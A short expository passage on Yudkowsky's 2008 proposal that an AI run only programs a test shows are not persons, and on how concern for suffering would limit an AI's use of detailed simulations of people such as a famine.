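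In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested, as a safeguard, that an AI run a program only if a test showed that the program was certainly not a person. The test could reject many harmless programs, as long as it never cleared a conscious one. Nobody has built such a test for detailed simulations of people, and an AI with no concern for suffering would have no reason to use it.

An AI that cared about suffering would have fewer substitutes for studying living people, because the people in a detailed simulation of a famine might really suffer. It would have to learn about famines from records or cruder models, or leave some of its questions unanswered.
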